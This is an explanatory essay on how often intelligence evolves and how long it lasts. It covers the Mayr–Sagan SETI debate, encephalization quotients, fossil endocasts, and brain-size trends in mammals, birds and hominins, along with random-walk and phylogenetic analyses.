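# How often intelligence evolves and how long it lasts: the evolutionary evidence

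## What is being counted: brain size, intelligence and technological species

Life on Earth began about 3.8 billion years ago, and since then one species, *Homo sapiens*, has built a civilization that someone on another planet could detect. Biologists and astronomers have long disagreed about whether this was a fluke or something that happens sooner or later wherever animals evolve. Most of the usable evidence comes from Earth: fossil skulls, the brains and behaviour of living animals, breeding experiments, and the record of which groups died out. This evidence bears on how often large brains and flexible behaviour evolve, how often they lead to technology, and whether they help a group of animals survive.

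In 1995 the biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan debated the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), the effort to find radio signals from other stars, in a small SETI newsletter. The Planetary Society reprinted the texts a year later as Mayr and Sagan (1996), *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan*. Mayr, of Harvard, was one of the century's leading evolutionary biologists, and he thought SETI was hopeless. He argued that bacteria and their relatives were the only life on Earth for two billion years and never evolved intelligence, and that no fungus or plant did either. Of the 28 or more animal phyla, the broadest divisions of the animal kingdom, only the chordates (chiefly the backboned animals) evolved it, and "doubtfully" the cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish). Of the perhaps 50 billion species that have ever lived, a number Mayr admitted was speculative,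 one founded a civilization.

Carl Sagan of Cornell agreed that evolution has no plan, but he thought that intelligence is usually an advantage, and he believed that fossils show it increasing over time. For him, any creature that could build and operate a radio telescope would count, whatever its body or evolutionary history.

Mayr and Sagan were counting different things, and neither used one measure consistently. Mayr granted "rudiments" of intelligence to ravens, parrots, porpoises, monkeys and apes, but left them out of his total because none had founded a civilization. His count by phylum also leaves them out as separate cases, since ravens, dolphins and humans are all chordates. The same animals give several cases if we count separate groups of intelligent birds and mammals, but only one if we count species that build radio telescopes. Sagan used a trend in brains as evidence about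 telescope-building species, which goes well beyond what the trend shows.

Mayr's rate is also per species, while SETI needs a rate per planet, and the first can be tiny even when the second is large. Suppose each species has one chance in 50 billion of founding a civilization, independently of all the others. A planet that produces 50 billion species then has a chance of 1 − (1 − 1/50,000,000,000)^50,000,000,000, or about 63 percent, of producing at least one civilization. Sagan made the same point without the arithmetic. He replied that if Earth is a fair sample, planets like it tend to produce a technological species well before their stars die, and if it is not, the one-in-50-billion argument fails too.

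### Three rates

The Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake devised in the early 1960s to estimate the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy, has separate factors for some of these things. The factors it multiplies include the fraction of inhabited planets on which intelligent life evolves, the fraction of those on which a communicating technical civilization develops, and the fraction of a planet's lifetime during which such a civilization exists. The evolutionary evidence falls under similar headings, but here the unit is a group of animals on one planet rather than a planet.

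The first rate is how often complex cognition originates, meaning flexible problem solving, social learning and tool use like that seen in apes, crows, parrots, dolphins and elephants. There are enough cases to study. The second is how often animals with complex cognition give rise to a technological species, one whose skills and tools accumulate over generations (cumulative culture) until they can support a civilization detectable from space. Humans are the only known case. The third is how often lineages with either trait die out. The fossil record and modern extinctions provide data on large-brained animals, but the only known technological lineage has not died out.

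A high value for one rate implies little about the others. Animals as intelligent as crows could evolve many times on a planet where no species ever builds a radio telescope. To explain why they have found no signs of other civilizations, some astronomers propose a Great Filter, meaning whatever step or steps make a visible civilization so unlikely. It could lie at any of these three points or at an earlier one.

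### Lineages and independent cases

Mayr had said that bacteria and protists (single-celled organisms with a nucleus) never evolved smartness. Sagan replied that they did, because they are our ancestors. A lineage is a species or group of species followed through time, with its ancestors and descendants, and one ancestral population can give rise to many. Sagan's reply confuses our ancestors with the other lineages descended from them. Lineweaver's *Paleontological Tests* (2007) sides with Mayr. The bacteria that matter for the count are those whose lineages split from the one that led to humans. They have had about three billion years to become intelligent and have not.

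Counting a trait's origins means counting the branches of the evolutionary tree on which it appeared, not the species that now have it. Ravens and jackdaws both have large brains for birds, probably because their common ancestor did. Treating each crow species as a separate case would therefore count a single event dozens of times. Phylogenetic comparison, a family of statistical methods, is designed to prevent this by accounting for how species are related. Convergent evolution is the separate appearance of a trait in lineages whose common ancestor lacked it, such as wings in birds, bats and insects.

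Lineweaver, an astronomer, thinks even true convergence is weaker evidence than it seems. The last common ancestor of humans and dolphins lived about 85 million years ago and had a small brain, while both descendants have large ones. But that ancestor already had a head, a brain and genetic machinery, inherited from some 500 million years of evolution, for adjusting the size of its parts. This machinery allowed its descendants a limited range of changes, and two of them changed in the same way. Lifeforms elsewhere would not have inherited it, so on this view convergence among mammals cannot be generalized to other planets.

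This is a good argument against extrapolating from dolphins to aliens, but it matters much less for a count of what happens on Earth once animals with heads exist. It is also weakest for the most distantly related animals. Mussini (2023), in *Children of time*, points to the cephalopods. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates plausibly had no brain, yet octopuses solve puzzles. Octopuses are the closest thing we have to a sample from another biosphere, though that ancestor was still an animal, with an animal's genes.

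Our own lineage has to be treated differently from all the others. Whether technological species arise on one inhabited planet in ten or one in ten billion, everyone who asks how likely they are will live on a planet where one arose. The bare fact that humans evolved therefore cannot help us choose between the two rates. This is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because only places with observers have anyone there to look. It undercuts both sides of the 1995 debate, because Sagan's single success and the "one" in Mayr's one in 50 billion are both our own species, which had to exist for anyone to count it.

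Other lineages are free, or nearly free, of this constraint. Mussini points out that the preconditions of technology had to come together once for anyone to exist and ask the question, but not several times. Human existence did not require clever crows or octopuses, so their existence is evidence that such animals are not very hard to evolve. Chimpanzees are a mixed case. Any intelligence they inherited from their common ancestor with humans was part of our own evolution and had to be there, so only the intelligence they have evolved since then is independent evidence.

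Lineweaver describes a related bias, which comes from the choice of trait. Humans ask about brains because human brains are extreme, and any extreme feature of a living species will appear to have been growing all along when traced back through its ancestors. He illustrates this with a mock "nasalization quotient", nose length over body length, which rises over 200 million years and ends at the elephant. No one takes that trend to mean that evolution favours long noses. He argues that much of the rise in the classic graph of brain size comes from the line that leads to humans, and that most of the other groups on it stayed flat after they branched off. The three exceptions worth explaining are birds, dolphins, and the hoofed mammals together with carnivores.

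### The encephalization quotient

The graph in question descends from the work of Harry Jerison of the University of California, Los Angeles, who spent decades measuring the brains of living and fossil animals. Raw brain size was of little use to him for comparing a shrew with a rhinoceros, since large bodies come with large brains. His solution was the encephalization quotient (EQ), an animal's actual brain mass divided by the brain mass one would predict from its body mass. For mammals his prediction, with both masses in grams, is

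expected brain mass = 0.12 × (body mass)^(2/3)

and the average living mammal scores 1. A 65 kg human has a body mass of 65,000 g. Raised to the power 2/3 this is about 1,616, and multiplying by 0.12 gives an expected brain of 194 g. An actual brain of 1,350 g divided by 194 g gives an EQ of about 7.0. An African elephant with a body of 3.9 tonnes has an expected brain of about 2,970 g. Its actual brain, at 4,800 g, is more than three times the size of a human's, yet its EQ is only about 1.6.

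The exponent comes from geometry. When a body grows without changing shape, its surface area grows as the 2/3 power of its volume, and Jerison thought of the brain as holding a map of the body's surface. In his last paper, *Digitized endocasts and brains* (Jerison, Early and colleagues, 2025), he still fixed the exponent at exactly 2/3 on theoretical grounds rather than fitting it to the data. His coauthors, who finished the work after his death, warn that its regressions do not account for how species are related and that the field has moved to newer equations.

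The choice of exponent affects EQs substantially. Some researchers prefer 3/4. A line with that slope that meets Jerison's at a body mass of 1 kg would lower the human EQ from 7.0 to about 4.9 and the elephant's from 1.6 to about 0.8, moving the elephant from above the mammalian average to below it. Later work suggests that the true relation is a curve, which no single exponent fits. EQ is therefore a reasonable way to compare animals of similar size, but a ranking that includes both dolphins and monkeys partly reflects the choice of line. Below, "relative brain size" means brain size compared with what is expected for an animal of that body size, whichever line is used.

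### What brain size predicts about behaviour

Brain size matters to the three rates only if it is related to what animals can do. *Bird brains* (Chappell, 2016) identifies two persistent problems in the search for a link: how best to measure brain size, and how to compare cognitive abilities between species at all.

For the second problem, the most productive method has been to count birdwatchers' reports, published as short notes in ornithology journals, of birds eating something new or getting food in a new way. *Behavioral flexibility* (2020) describes how Louis Lefebvre and colleagues did this for 17 orders of birds in North America and the British Isles, and found more innovations in groups with larger forebrains for their body size. Similar correlations turned up in Australasian birds, primates and carnivores. Because such counts may depend on the observers as much as on the birds,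 *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* (2024) compared them with tests of captive songbirds and their relatives. After correction for how much researchers had studied each species, those with more reports of new foraging techniques solved more problems. So did species with larger brains, in both absolute and relative terms. Reports of eating a new food did not predict problem-solving, perhaps because that only requires being willing to try it.

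Tool use fits the same pattern, at least in primates. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in-between* (2025), a review of how tool use originates, reports that tool use correlates across primate species with innovation, social learning, extractive foraging and tactical deception, closely enough that a single statistical factor can represent all five. That factor correlates with the volume of the neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain, and predicts scores in laboratory tests.

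*Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* (2021) reports no correlation between innovation and brain size in 144 bird species living outside their native range, with coefficients between −0.09 and zero. This was a simple correlation in an unusual sample, run as a side check in a study of something else. I would not give it more weight than the larger surveys, but it shows that the link can be absent in a particular set of species.

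Tests of inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulsive action, have caused the most trouble. In the cylinder task, an animal learns to take food from the open ends of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal must still go to an open end instead of reaching straight for the food it can see. In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues gave this and a second task to 567 animals of 36 species, only seven of them birds. They found that absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success, and great apes scored highest. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, ran the cylinder task on three species of crow and compared the results with MacLean's.

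| Species | Brain volume (cm³) | Correct on cylinder task |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 368.4 | 100% |
| Raven | 14.5 | 100% |
| Jackdaw | 5.2 | 97% |
| Gorilla | 490.4 | 94.4% |
| New Caledonian crow | 7.3 | 92% |
| Rhesus macaque | 89.0 | 80% |
| Western scrub jay | 2.9 | 76.7% |

Jackdaws thus did slightly better than gorillas, although their brains are about one ninety-fourth the size. The samples were small (five ravens and ten each of the others), the crows had grown up around transparent objects, and several of MacLean's birds improved from trial to trial, as if still learning what a clear tube is. Even so, a given absolute brain size clearly does not predict the same performance in birds as in mammals. Across the ten bird species, both absolute and relative brain size predicted success, and absolute size was a rather better predictor.

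The cylinder task may not measure anything very deep. Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, reanalysed several sets of primate data and found that tests said to measure inhibition mostly fail to correlate with one another. They class the cylinder task as a test of causal reasoning. On the other task, where an animal must stop searching a cup that used to hold food, only monkeys and apes beat chance, and the link with brain size held only among them. Few other species took that test, including just four birds, so the negative results for them are weak evidence. *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals* (Loyant, Collins and Joly, 2025), a review of 143 papers, also found that many of the tests lack proven validity and reliability.

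There are decent arguments for using either relative or absolute brain size, and *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* (2022) sets them out. A bigger body needs more brain tissue for sensation and movement, which a relative measure subtracts. But a brain that grows in absolute terms also has to reorganize into more specialized parts, which a relative measure misses. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* (2013) reports that both measures work in primates, but that in birds, very large and fairly unintelligent species such as ostriches and emus spoil the correlation between innovation and absolute size. A third candidate, the number of neurons, may explain how a raven keeps up with a chimpanzee, because birds pack their neurons more densely. It also predicts innovation in birds, according to a 2022 survey cited in *Recent developments in parrot cognition*.

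Far fewer measures are available for extinct animals. A fossil skull preserves the size and outer shape of the brain cavity, and the rest of the skeleton allows an estimate of body mass. Researchers have to infer neuron counts and behaviour from living relatives, where there are any.

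## Skull casts: brain size through geological time

An endocast, a cast of the inside of a skull, is the main evidence for brain size in extinct animals. Some form naturally when sediment fills the empty braincase and hardens, and erosion later strips away enough bone to expose the cast without wearing off its surface. Researchers used to make others by pouring latex or plaster into fossil skulls, which usually meant opening up a specimen that might be the only one of its species. In the 1990s Timothy Rowe helped found a laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin that made high-resolution X-ray (CT) scans of fossils. Researchers can trace the braincase in such scans slice by slice and build the cast on a computer, leaving the skull whole. Balanoff (2024), in *Dinosaur palaeoneurology*, calls CT scanning a turning point because most palaeontology centres now have a scanner.

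### From cast to EQ

Brain tissue is only about 4 percent denser than water, so many researchers have simply read a cast of 100 cm³ as a brain of 100 g. But brains do not fill skulls. Membranes, blood vessels and fluid take up the rest of the space, and Waugh and Thewissen (2021), in *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans*, found that the brain's share runs from 33 to 98 percent in living placental mammals (the group that includes nearly all mammals except marsupials and egg-layers). Goats fill about three quarters of the cavity. The low extreme is a bowhead whale with a cavity of 8,400 cm³ and a brain of 2,948 g. From 26 living species they derived a correction:

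log₁₀(brain mass in g) = 0.933 × log₁₀(cavity volume in cm³) + 0.088

With the correction, a cavity of 100 cm³ implies a brain of about 90 g, and one of 1,000 cm³ a brain of about 770 g. Skipping it overestimates brain size proportionally more in large animals than in small ones.

The problem is worse for dinosaurs, many of which had large blood-filled spaces between brain and bone. Balanoff's example is a recent estimate by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who used cast volumes to infer that *Tyrannosaurus rex* had as many neurons in its forebrain as some primates. That estimate depends heavily on how much of the braincase the brain filled.

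EQ also depends on body mass, which is often less certain than brain mass. Published body mass estimates for *Dorudon atrox*, a whale that lived about 39 million years ago, range from 1,023 to 2,240 kg. Because expected brain mass grows as the 2/3 power of body mass, the same *Dorudon* skull could give EQs that differ by a factor of 1.7.

Variation between individuals matters much less. Jerison and colleagues measured eight skulls of *Bathygenys reevesi*, a small extinct hoofed mammal, and got volumes from 10.4 to 14.0 ml, with a standard deviation of about 11 percent of the mean. A single good skull, which is often all there is, can therefore represent its species reasonably well.

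A cast also records some of the brain's shape. In most mammals a groove called the rhinal fissure marks the lower edge of the neocortex, so researchers can measure how much of the brain's surface the neocortex covers. In Jerison's data the average share rises from about 15 percent 60 million years ago to 58 percent today. Almost half of his living specimens are primates, which have unusually large shares, but this doesn't explain the rise, because the other living mammals in his table still average about 55 percent.

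### The rising curves

Jerison's best-known graph shows the EQ of groups of vertebrates over the past 200 million years. On it, the common ancestor of humans, dolphins and hoofed mammals, which lived about 85 million years ago, has an EQ near 0.2, a fifth of the average for living mammals.

The horse family shows one branch in more detail. Tilly Edinger, who founded the study of fossil brains, published a series of horse endocasts in 1948, and Jerison scanned her specimens and several others.

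| Animal | Age (million years) | Cast volume (ml) | Body mass (kg) | EQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hyracotherium* | 52.9 | 24 | 10.7 | 0.41 |
| *Mesohippus* | 32 | 86 | 28.5 | 0.77 |
| *Merychippus* | 15 | 232 | 106 | 0.86 |
| *Pliohippus* | 5 | 289 | 170 | 0.79 |
| *Equus occidentalis* | 0.03 | 869 | 550 | 1.08 |
| Arabian horse | living | 669 | 400 | 1.03 |
| Draft horse | living | 881 | 800 | 0.85 |

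Cast volume grew 36-fold between *Hyracotherium* and *Equus occidentalis*, but EQ grew only 2.6-fold. More than half of the increase in EQ came before 32 million years ago. The two living breeds belong to the same species, but their EQs differ by 0.18, twice the range among the three fossil horses from *Mesohippus* to *Pliohippus*.

Dale Russell, a Canadian palaeontologist, looked at a much longer span in *Exponential evolution* (1983). Instead of averages he plotted the highest EQ reached by any animal at each date, and fitted the line

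ln EQ = 0.0135 × (531 − t) − 6.23

where t is the date in millions of years ago. A straight line in the logarithm means exponential growth. On this one the maximum EQ doubles about every 51 million years, from 0.002 at the start to about 2.6 today.

The growth is "roughly exponential" only in a loose sense. Russell had no suitable early skulls, so he used living animals that resemble ancient forms (the lancelet, the lamprey and the coelacanth) to represent the Palaeozoic, the era that ended 252 million years ago. Three of the most recent points are species of *Homo*. The line gives about 1.05 for 66 million years ago, when the large dinosaurs died out, although Jerison's graph has mammals near 0.2 not long before. For today it gives 2.6, far below the human value. The real maximum seems to have stayed below the line for a long time and then risen faster.

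A single skull can also cast doubt on the early part of Russell's line. Michael Laaß and Anders Kaestner (2017) described the braincase of *Kawingasaurus*, a small burrowing relative of the mammals' ancestors that lived about 255 million years ago. Its EQ was 0.52, three times that of comparable animals of its time and about six times the value on the line. It seems to have used its enlarged brain regions mainly to find its way underground.

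### Mammals after the dinosaurs

The skulls of the first mammals to spread after the mass extinction show a fall in relative brain size, whereas Russell's curve suggests a steady climb. Until recently, researchers had very few such skulls. Jerison thought that the early placentals were scaled-up versions of their small predecessors, with brains that only kept pace with their bodies. Jeroen Smaers and colleagues argued in 2021 that relative brain size had increased after the extinction, but their comparison included no skulls from the Paleocene, the epoch from 66 to 56 million years ago.

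Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues filled the gap in *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction* (2022) with 34 new CT scans, half from the Paleocene and half from the next epoch, the Eocene, which ended 34 million years ago. They used a version of the EQ that accounts for how species are related, and found that Paleocene mammals had smaller brains for their size than the mammals that had lived alongside the dinosaurs. The brains of Paleocene mammals had grown, but their bodies had grown faster. *Arctocyon*, which lived about 58 million years ago, is an extreme example. Jerison's table lists a 16 kg body and a 7 ml cast, for an EQ of 0.09, whereas a living coyote of 15 kg has a 73 ml brain.

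About ten million years after the extinction, relative brain size began to rise independently in several of the groups that are still alive: primates, rodents, carnivores, the horse and rhinoceros group, and the even-toed hoofed mammals, whose descendants include whales. Most of the increase was in the neocortex and in the petrosal lobules, parts of the cerebellum that help to control eye movements. The olfactory bulbs, which process smell, became a smaller part of the brain. Meat-eaters and omnivores did not have larger brains for their body size than plant-eaters in the Paleocene, but they did in the Eocene. These results held under different family trees, body mass estimates and dates for the first placentals.

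Bertrand and colleagues explain the sequence by competition. With the dinosaurs gone, a mammal could prosper just by getting bigger, and better senses and larger brains became an advantage only once ecosystems filled up. The University of Edinburgh's *Mammals put brawn before brains after dinosaurs died out* (2022), an announcement of the results, also suggests that a large brain would probably have been a handicap at first because it uses so much energy. The skulls show the order of events but not the reason for it, since no one can measure Paleocene competition directly. They do rule out large relative brain size as the reason placentals recovered. The older, smaller-brained groups later died out while the larger-brained newcomers spread, and *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* reports a similar difference between species that died out and species that survived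 in much more recent extinctions.

### Whales and elephants

Whales have the largest increase in relative brain size outside the human line. Stephen Montgomery and colleagues (2013) estimated an EQ of about 0.47 for the last common ancestor of whales and hippos, and found little change in the earliest whales. In their reconstruction, EQ then rose in two pulses. The first, about 35 million years ago, took the ancestor of all living whales to about 1.4. The second came 15 to 20 million years ago with the origin of the group that contains dolphins, which now have EQs of 4 to 5. In some of these lineages, relative brain size grew faster over the last 10 million years than in ours.

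Waugh and Thewissen think the first pulse is partly an error caused by how earlier researchers estimated body weight. For whales older than 34 million years, those researchers had mostly used vertebrae or body length. For later whales, they had mostly used the width of the occipital condyles, the knobs of bone where the skull meets the neck. The method therefore changed exactly when the jump appeared. When Waugh and Thewissen used condyle width throughout, with a new calibration from 27 living species, they found no significant change at the origin of toothed whales. The increase came 5 million years earlier, in a family of fully aquatic whales called basilosaurids.

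The new date fits neither of the causes researchers had proposed for the supposed jump, echolocation and cooling seas. But the samples are tiny. The comparison involves three species from before the increase, three basilosaurids and four early toothed whales, and it lacks two of the earliest whale families. The second pulse is not in dispute. EQ has also fallen in right and bowhead whales, which have some of the lowest EQs of any mammal, largely because their bodies became enormous.

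The elephant record begins with *Moeritherium*, a semi-aquatic animal that lived about 35 million years ago. Julien Benoit and colleagues (2019) give it an EQ of about 0.2, while Jerison's table has 0.36, which shows how much careful estimates can differ. For several million years brains and bodies grew in step. From about 30 million years ago relative brain size rose in stages, and by about 8 million years ago, when elephants and mammoths shared an ancestor, it had probably reached the level of living elephants. It fell again in some extinct branches.

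The dwarf elephant *Palaeoloxodon falconeri*, which lived on Sicily about half a million years ago, had the highest EQ in the elephant group, about 4, the same as a dolphin's. Its ancestors were giants, and its EQ may be high partly because an elephant's brain cannot shrink below a certain size and still work, however small the body becomes. A high EQ may therefore not be the product of selection for a better brain.

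### Birds and hominins

Shrinking bodies also explain much of the increase in birds' relative brain size. Daniel Ksepka and colleagues (2020) analysed casts from 12 extinct species on the line leading to birds and from more than 2,000 species of birds. According to Balanoff's summary of their findings, brains and bodies were both shrinking at the origin of Paraves, the group that contains birds and their closest dinosaur relatives, but bodies shrank faster, so relative brain size rose. If selection was involved, it may have favoured small bodies suited to life in trees. By this stage the group had reached the relative brain size of the common ancestor of living birds.

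Soon after the extinction 66 million years ago, the ancestors of most living birds changed again, evolving larger brains and smaller bodies. Several groups then separately evolved much larger brains for their body size. Parrots did so mainly by becoming smaller. In crows, bodies grew and brains grew faster still, as they did in hominins, the lineage that split from the chimpanzees' and led to humans. Fossil crows are mostly fragments of limb bones, so the evidence for crows comes largely from living species placed on a dated family tree.

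Hominin skulls are far better dated. In Jerison's table, a chimpanzee has a cast of 371 ml and an EQ of 2.3, *Australopithecus robustus* (an extinct African hominin) has 530 ml and 3.8, and a modern human has 1,370 ml and 6.7. Researchers have long argued over whether hominin brains grew in jumps, with each new species starting out larger-brained than the last, or gradually within species.

In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (2024), Thomas Püschel and colleagues used a statistical model that separates change over time within each species from differences between species, while allowing for body size and how closely species are related. Over about 7 million years, relative brain size increased through gradual growth within species, and this growth was faster in more recent species. The remaining differences between species were related to body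 mass, not time. Selection that kept favouring larger brains would produce this repeated growth in the same direction. Neanderthals are further evidence for this, because their line separated from ours more than 430,000 years ago and both lines reached skull casts above 1,400 cm³.

### Two objections to the trend

Lineweaver has two objections to Jerison's graph, neither of which depends on the quality of the skulls. The first is that choosing a trait because humans are extreme in it guarantees an apparent trend, which he illustrates with the elephant's nose. He adds that the same method also produces trends for traits that have shrunk. Humans have very small olfactory bulbs for the size of their brains, so the same sort of graph would appear to show an evolutionary trend toward losing the sense of smell.

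His second objection is that some lines on the graph stand for a single species, such as humans, while others stand for thousands. He calls this gerrymandering, since one successful species gets as much space as an entire order of animals without similar success. He argues that if the graph showed every species, some lines would rise, some would fall and the vast majority would stay flat.

The first objection is right about Russell's curve, whose most recent points are our own ancestors and relatives. It does not apply to the Eocene increases, because Bertrand and colleagues measured many groups whether or not they led to anything remarkable. The second objection also applies to Lineweaver's own version of the graph, whose flat lines are group averages that hide variation just as Jerison's do. For instance, he draws monkeys as flat, but fossil skulls analysed by Xijun Ni and colleagues (2019)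 suggest that the monkeys of the Americas and those of Africa and Asia started with similar, modest relative brain sizes, which then increased separately. His version also leaves out the three lineages whose EQ rose after they split from ours: birds, dolphins, and the hoofed mammals and carnivores.

### The random-walk model

Even if maximum brain size did rise, selection for larger brains may not be the cause. In a random-walk model, brain size in each lineage changes by chance and is no more likely to increase than to decrease. It cannot fall below zero but has no fixed upper limit, so some lineages will evolve much larger brains, and the record size will keep rising for as long as the process runs.

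The mathematics shows how fast. Suppose a typical lineage drifts a distance s in its first million years. After t million years the typical distance is s√t, because steps up and steps down partly cancel. Among n lineages, the one that has gone furthest up will be about

s × √(2t × ln n)

above the starting point. With a constant number of lineages, the record rises as the square root of time. It takes four times as long to get twice as far, so the curve flattens. Russell's curve steepens. Taking logarithms does not rescue the model, because Russell's line is straight in the logarithm of EQ and a square root still bends over. Bogonovich set out a quantitative test of this in *Intelligence's likelihood and evolutionary time frame* (2011), and the result was that chance wandering alone seems too slow to match Russell's exponential rise. Something has to speed it up.

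Mussini proposes that the missing factor is the number of species. If the number of lineages has grown exponentially over the past 540 million years, more and more of them have been taking random walks, giving more chances for one to reach an extreme. This would explain why clever animals cluster in the past few tens of millions of years without a special trigger, such as a cooler climate.

Mussini argues from the resemblance between the two curves, but the formula above allows a rough check. If the number of lineages grows as e^(rt), then ln n is rt, and the record rises as

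s × √(2r) × t

which is a straight line. Whether this matches Russell depends on what is wandering. If chance adds or subtracts fixed amounts of EQ, the record rises steadily and never accelerates. If chance changes brains by percentages, the straight line is in the logarithm of EQ, which is the shape Russell found. Percentage changes are the more natural assumption for an organ, so the proposal works in principle.

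It also requires only modest wandering. If the number of lineages doubled every 50 million years, for example, reproducing Russell's slope of 0.0135 would take a typical change of about 8 percent in a million years, or just under 30 percent in ten million. Horses changed faster than that between *Hyracotherium* and *Mesohippus*.

Mussini's argument has two weak points. First, palaeontologists disagree about whether diversity has grown exponentially or levelled off, and gaps in the older record make it hard to tell. Pedro Cermeño and colleagues (2022) found in simulations that regional diversity mostly grew exponentially between mass extinctions, which supports Mussini's argument. Second, the diversity curve Mussini compares with Russell's counts families of all organisms, including plants, but it should count only animals with brains, since only they can take part in the walk. And since one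 can choose s and r to fit almost any slope, the fit is not evidence for the model until someone measures both from fossils.

### How to tell selection from a random walk

Both explanations predict a rising maximum, so a rising maximum cannot tell them apart. The palaeontologist Daniel McShea proposed better tests in 1994. One is to look at the minimum. If selection generally favours larger brains, the smallest brains should get bigger too, whereas in a random walk some lineages stay near the lower limit. Another is to compare ancestors with their descendants and count the increases and decreases in brain size. In a random walk the two counts should be about equal, at least among animals well above the lower limit. A third is to examine a group that began with fairly large brains. If brain sizes in the group have spread evenly in both directions, there was probably no general push towards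 larger brains.

Selection for larger brains in some lineages at some times fits the skull evidence better than either a constant push toward larger brains in all animals or a pure random walk. Relative brain size fell in Paleocene mammals, some extinct elephants and the largest whales, and it barely changed in horses for ten million years, which is evidence against a constant push. A random walk could produce the widening spread among Eocene mammals. But it has trouble explaining why brain size mostly increased within hominin species, and some trouble explaining why it increased in several separate groups during the Eocene.

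Extinction complicates any such test, because the average can rise when small-brained groups die out, even if brains show no tendency to grow within the surviving groups. This may be part of what happened in the Eocene. Body size is a further complication. Relative brain size changes whenever body size does, so selection on body size alone can produce a trend in EQ. Researchers therefore have to model brain and body size separately, as Ksepka's team did for birds. The ancestor–descendant test also needs many more branches than the skulls of extinct animals supply, so Chris Venditti and colleagues ran their test for a trend on a family tree of about 1,500 mammal species, most of them alive today.

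## Family-tree comparisons: in which living groups brains grew

A family tree of 1,500 living mammals has nearly 3,000 branches, but nobody can measure the ancestors at its forks. Phylogenetic comparisons estimate those ancestors' brain sizes from their descendants, so the results depend on assumptions about how brains change.

### Working backwards from living species

A family-tree comparison starts with a tree that gives a date for every fork and a brain mass and body mass for each species at the tips. It also needs a rule for how these masses change along the branches, usually a random walk, in which the expected squared change is proportional to the time elapsed. Under this rule, the best estimate for an ancestor is an average of the species around it, each weighted by one over the time separating it from that ancestor.

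Suppose species A and B split 10 million years ago, and the line leading to both split from species C's line 20 million years ago. Their relative brain sizes are 1.0, 1.6 and 0.7. A and B are each 10 million years from their common ancestor. C is 30 million years away, 10 back to the older fork and 20 forward to the present. The estimate for the ancestor of A and B is then

(1.0/10 + 1.6/10 + 0.7/30) ÷ (1/10 + 1/10 + 1/30) ≈ 1.21

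so B's brain seems to have grown and A's to have shrunk. (Researchers do this with logarithms, but the principle is the same.)

An average always lies within the range of the numbers that go into it. If the real ancestor had a relative brain size of 0.5 and brains grew in all three lines, the calculation would still give 1.21. A plain reconstruction therefore cannot detect a trend that all the descendants share without further information.

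Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, estimated how fast brain size changed along each branch of the mammal family tree. Their model gives each branch a multiplier, r. A branch 10 million years long with an r of 3 counts as 30 million years of ordinary change. A computer tries many combinations of multipliers and favours those that best explain the brain sizes of the species at the tips. Adding up the adjusted branch lengths from the root of the tree to a species gives the total change in its ancestry.

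All living species are equally far from the root in time, so their totals differ only because some lineages changed faster. If species with high totals mostly have large brains, fast change mostly increased brain size. If it had decreased brain size just as often, many species with high totals would have small brains.

These comparisons work only if the tree and its dates are about right and extinction did not mainly remove lineages that changed in one direction. Selection is the most likely cause of fast change, but brains could also change faster because something that had held them back, such as a limited food supply, no longer did.

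### A curve instead of a straight line

Jerison's formula for expected brain size is a straight line on logarithmic scales, and most later researchers also fitted straight lines. Venditti and colleagues tested this on 1,504 mammal species. They first gave each order (a large group such as the rodents or the primates) its own line, and found that the lines tended to be steeper in orders of small animals and flatter in orders of large ones. Cutting a single curve into pieces and drawing a straight line through each piece would produce the same pattern. They then fitted one curve to all the mammals:

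log(brain) = a + b × log(body) + c × (log(body))²

Here c was about −0.019, so the curve bends downward. The Bayes factor measures how much better one model accounts for the data than another. Values above 2 counted as support, and the single curve had a Bayes factor of 156 over the separate lines. The curves did not differ significantly between orders. Brain size rises about 44 percent less with body size at the large end of the range than at the small end.

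Birds have the same kind of curve. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, extended the analysis to 4,679 species, from bees to whales, and found a similar curve in almost every group. They traced it to variation within species. In 376 vertebrate species with at least ten measured animals each, brain size rose less steeply with body size within large species than within small ones. Once the model allowed for this, the curve across species disappeared. No one knows why individuals of large species differ so little in brain size.

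The curve matters most for the largest animals. For a sperm whale, a straight line predicts a brain of about 12 kg, and Baker and colleagues' curve predicts about 7 kg. The real brain weighs about 7.8 kg, which is 65 percent of the straight line's prediction and 111 percent of the curve's.

EQ has this bias because it is calculated from a straight line. It understates relative brain size in very large animals, so the elephant's score of 1.6 is probably too low. It also understates brain growth in lineages that evolved larger bodies, as horses did, and overstates it in lineages whose bodies shrank, which is another reason to distrust the dwarf elephant's score of 4. Venditti and colleagues conclude that researchers need to retest earlier findings about which habits and habitats go with relatively large brains.

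### Three orders with a sustained rise

When Venditti and colleagues let the trend differ between mammal orders, they found a significant trend toward larger brains for body size in only three. It was strongest in primates, nearly as strong in carnivores (the order of dogs, cats, bears and seals), and about half as strong in rodents. The other mammals showed no trend, either group by group or pooled. Their analysis of all mammals together had seemed to confirm the Marsh–Lartet rule, an old claim that mammal brains tend to grow over time, because species with more change in their ancestry had larger brains for their body size.

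Ten groups in the analysis had enough species to get their own line. The three orders in which brains kept growing contain 773 of the 1,436 species in those ten groups, or a little over half.

Brain mass increased on more than 80 percent of the branches of the primate family tree, and body mass on fewer than 65 percent. Primates and carnivores were the only orders in which brain mass increased clearly more often than body growth would predict. These figures are evidence against some researchers' suggestion that primates have relatively large brains mainly because their bodies shrank. The trend toward larger brains in primates has lasted more than 55 million years.

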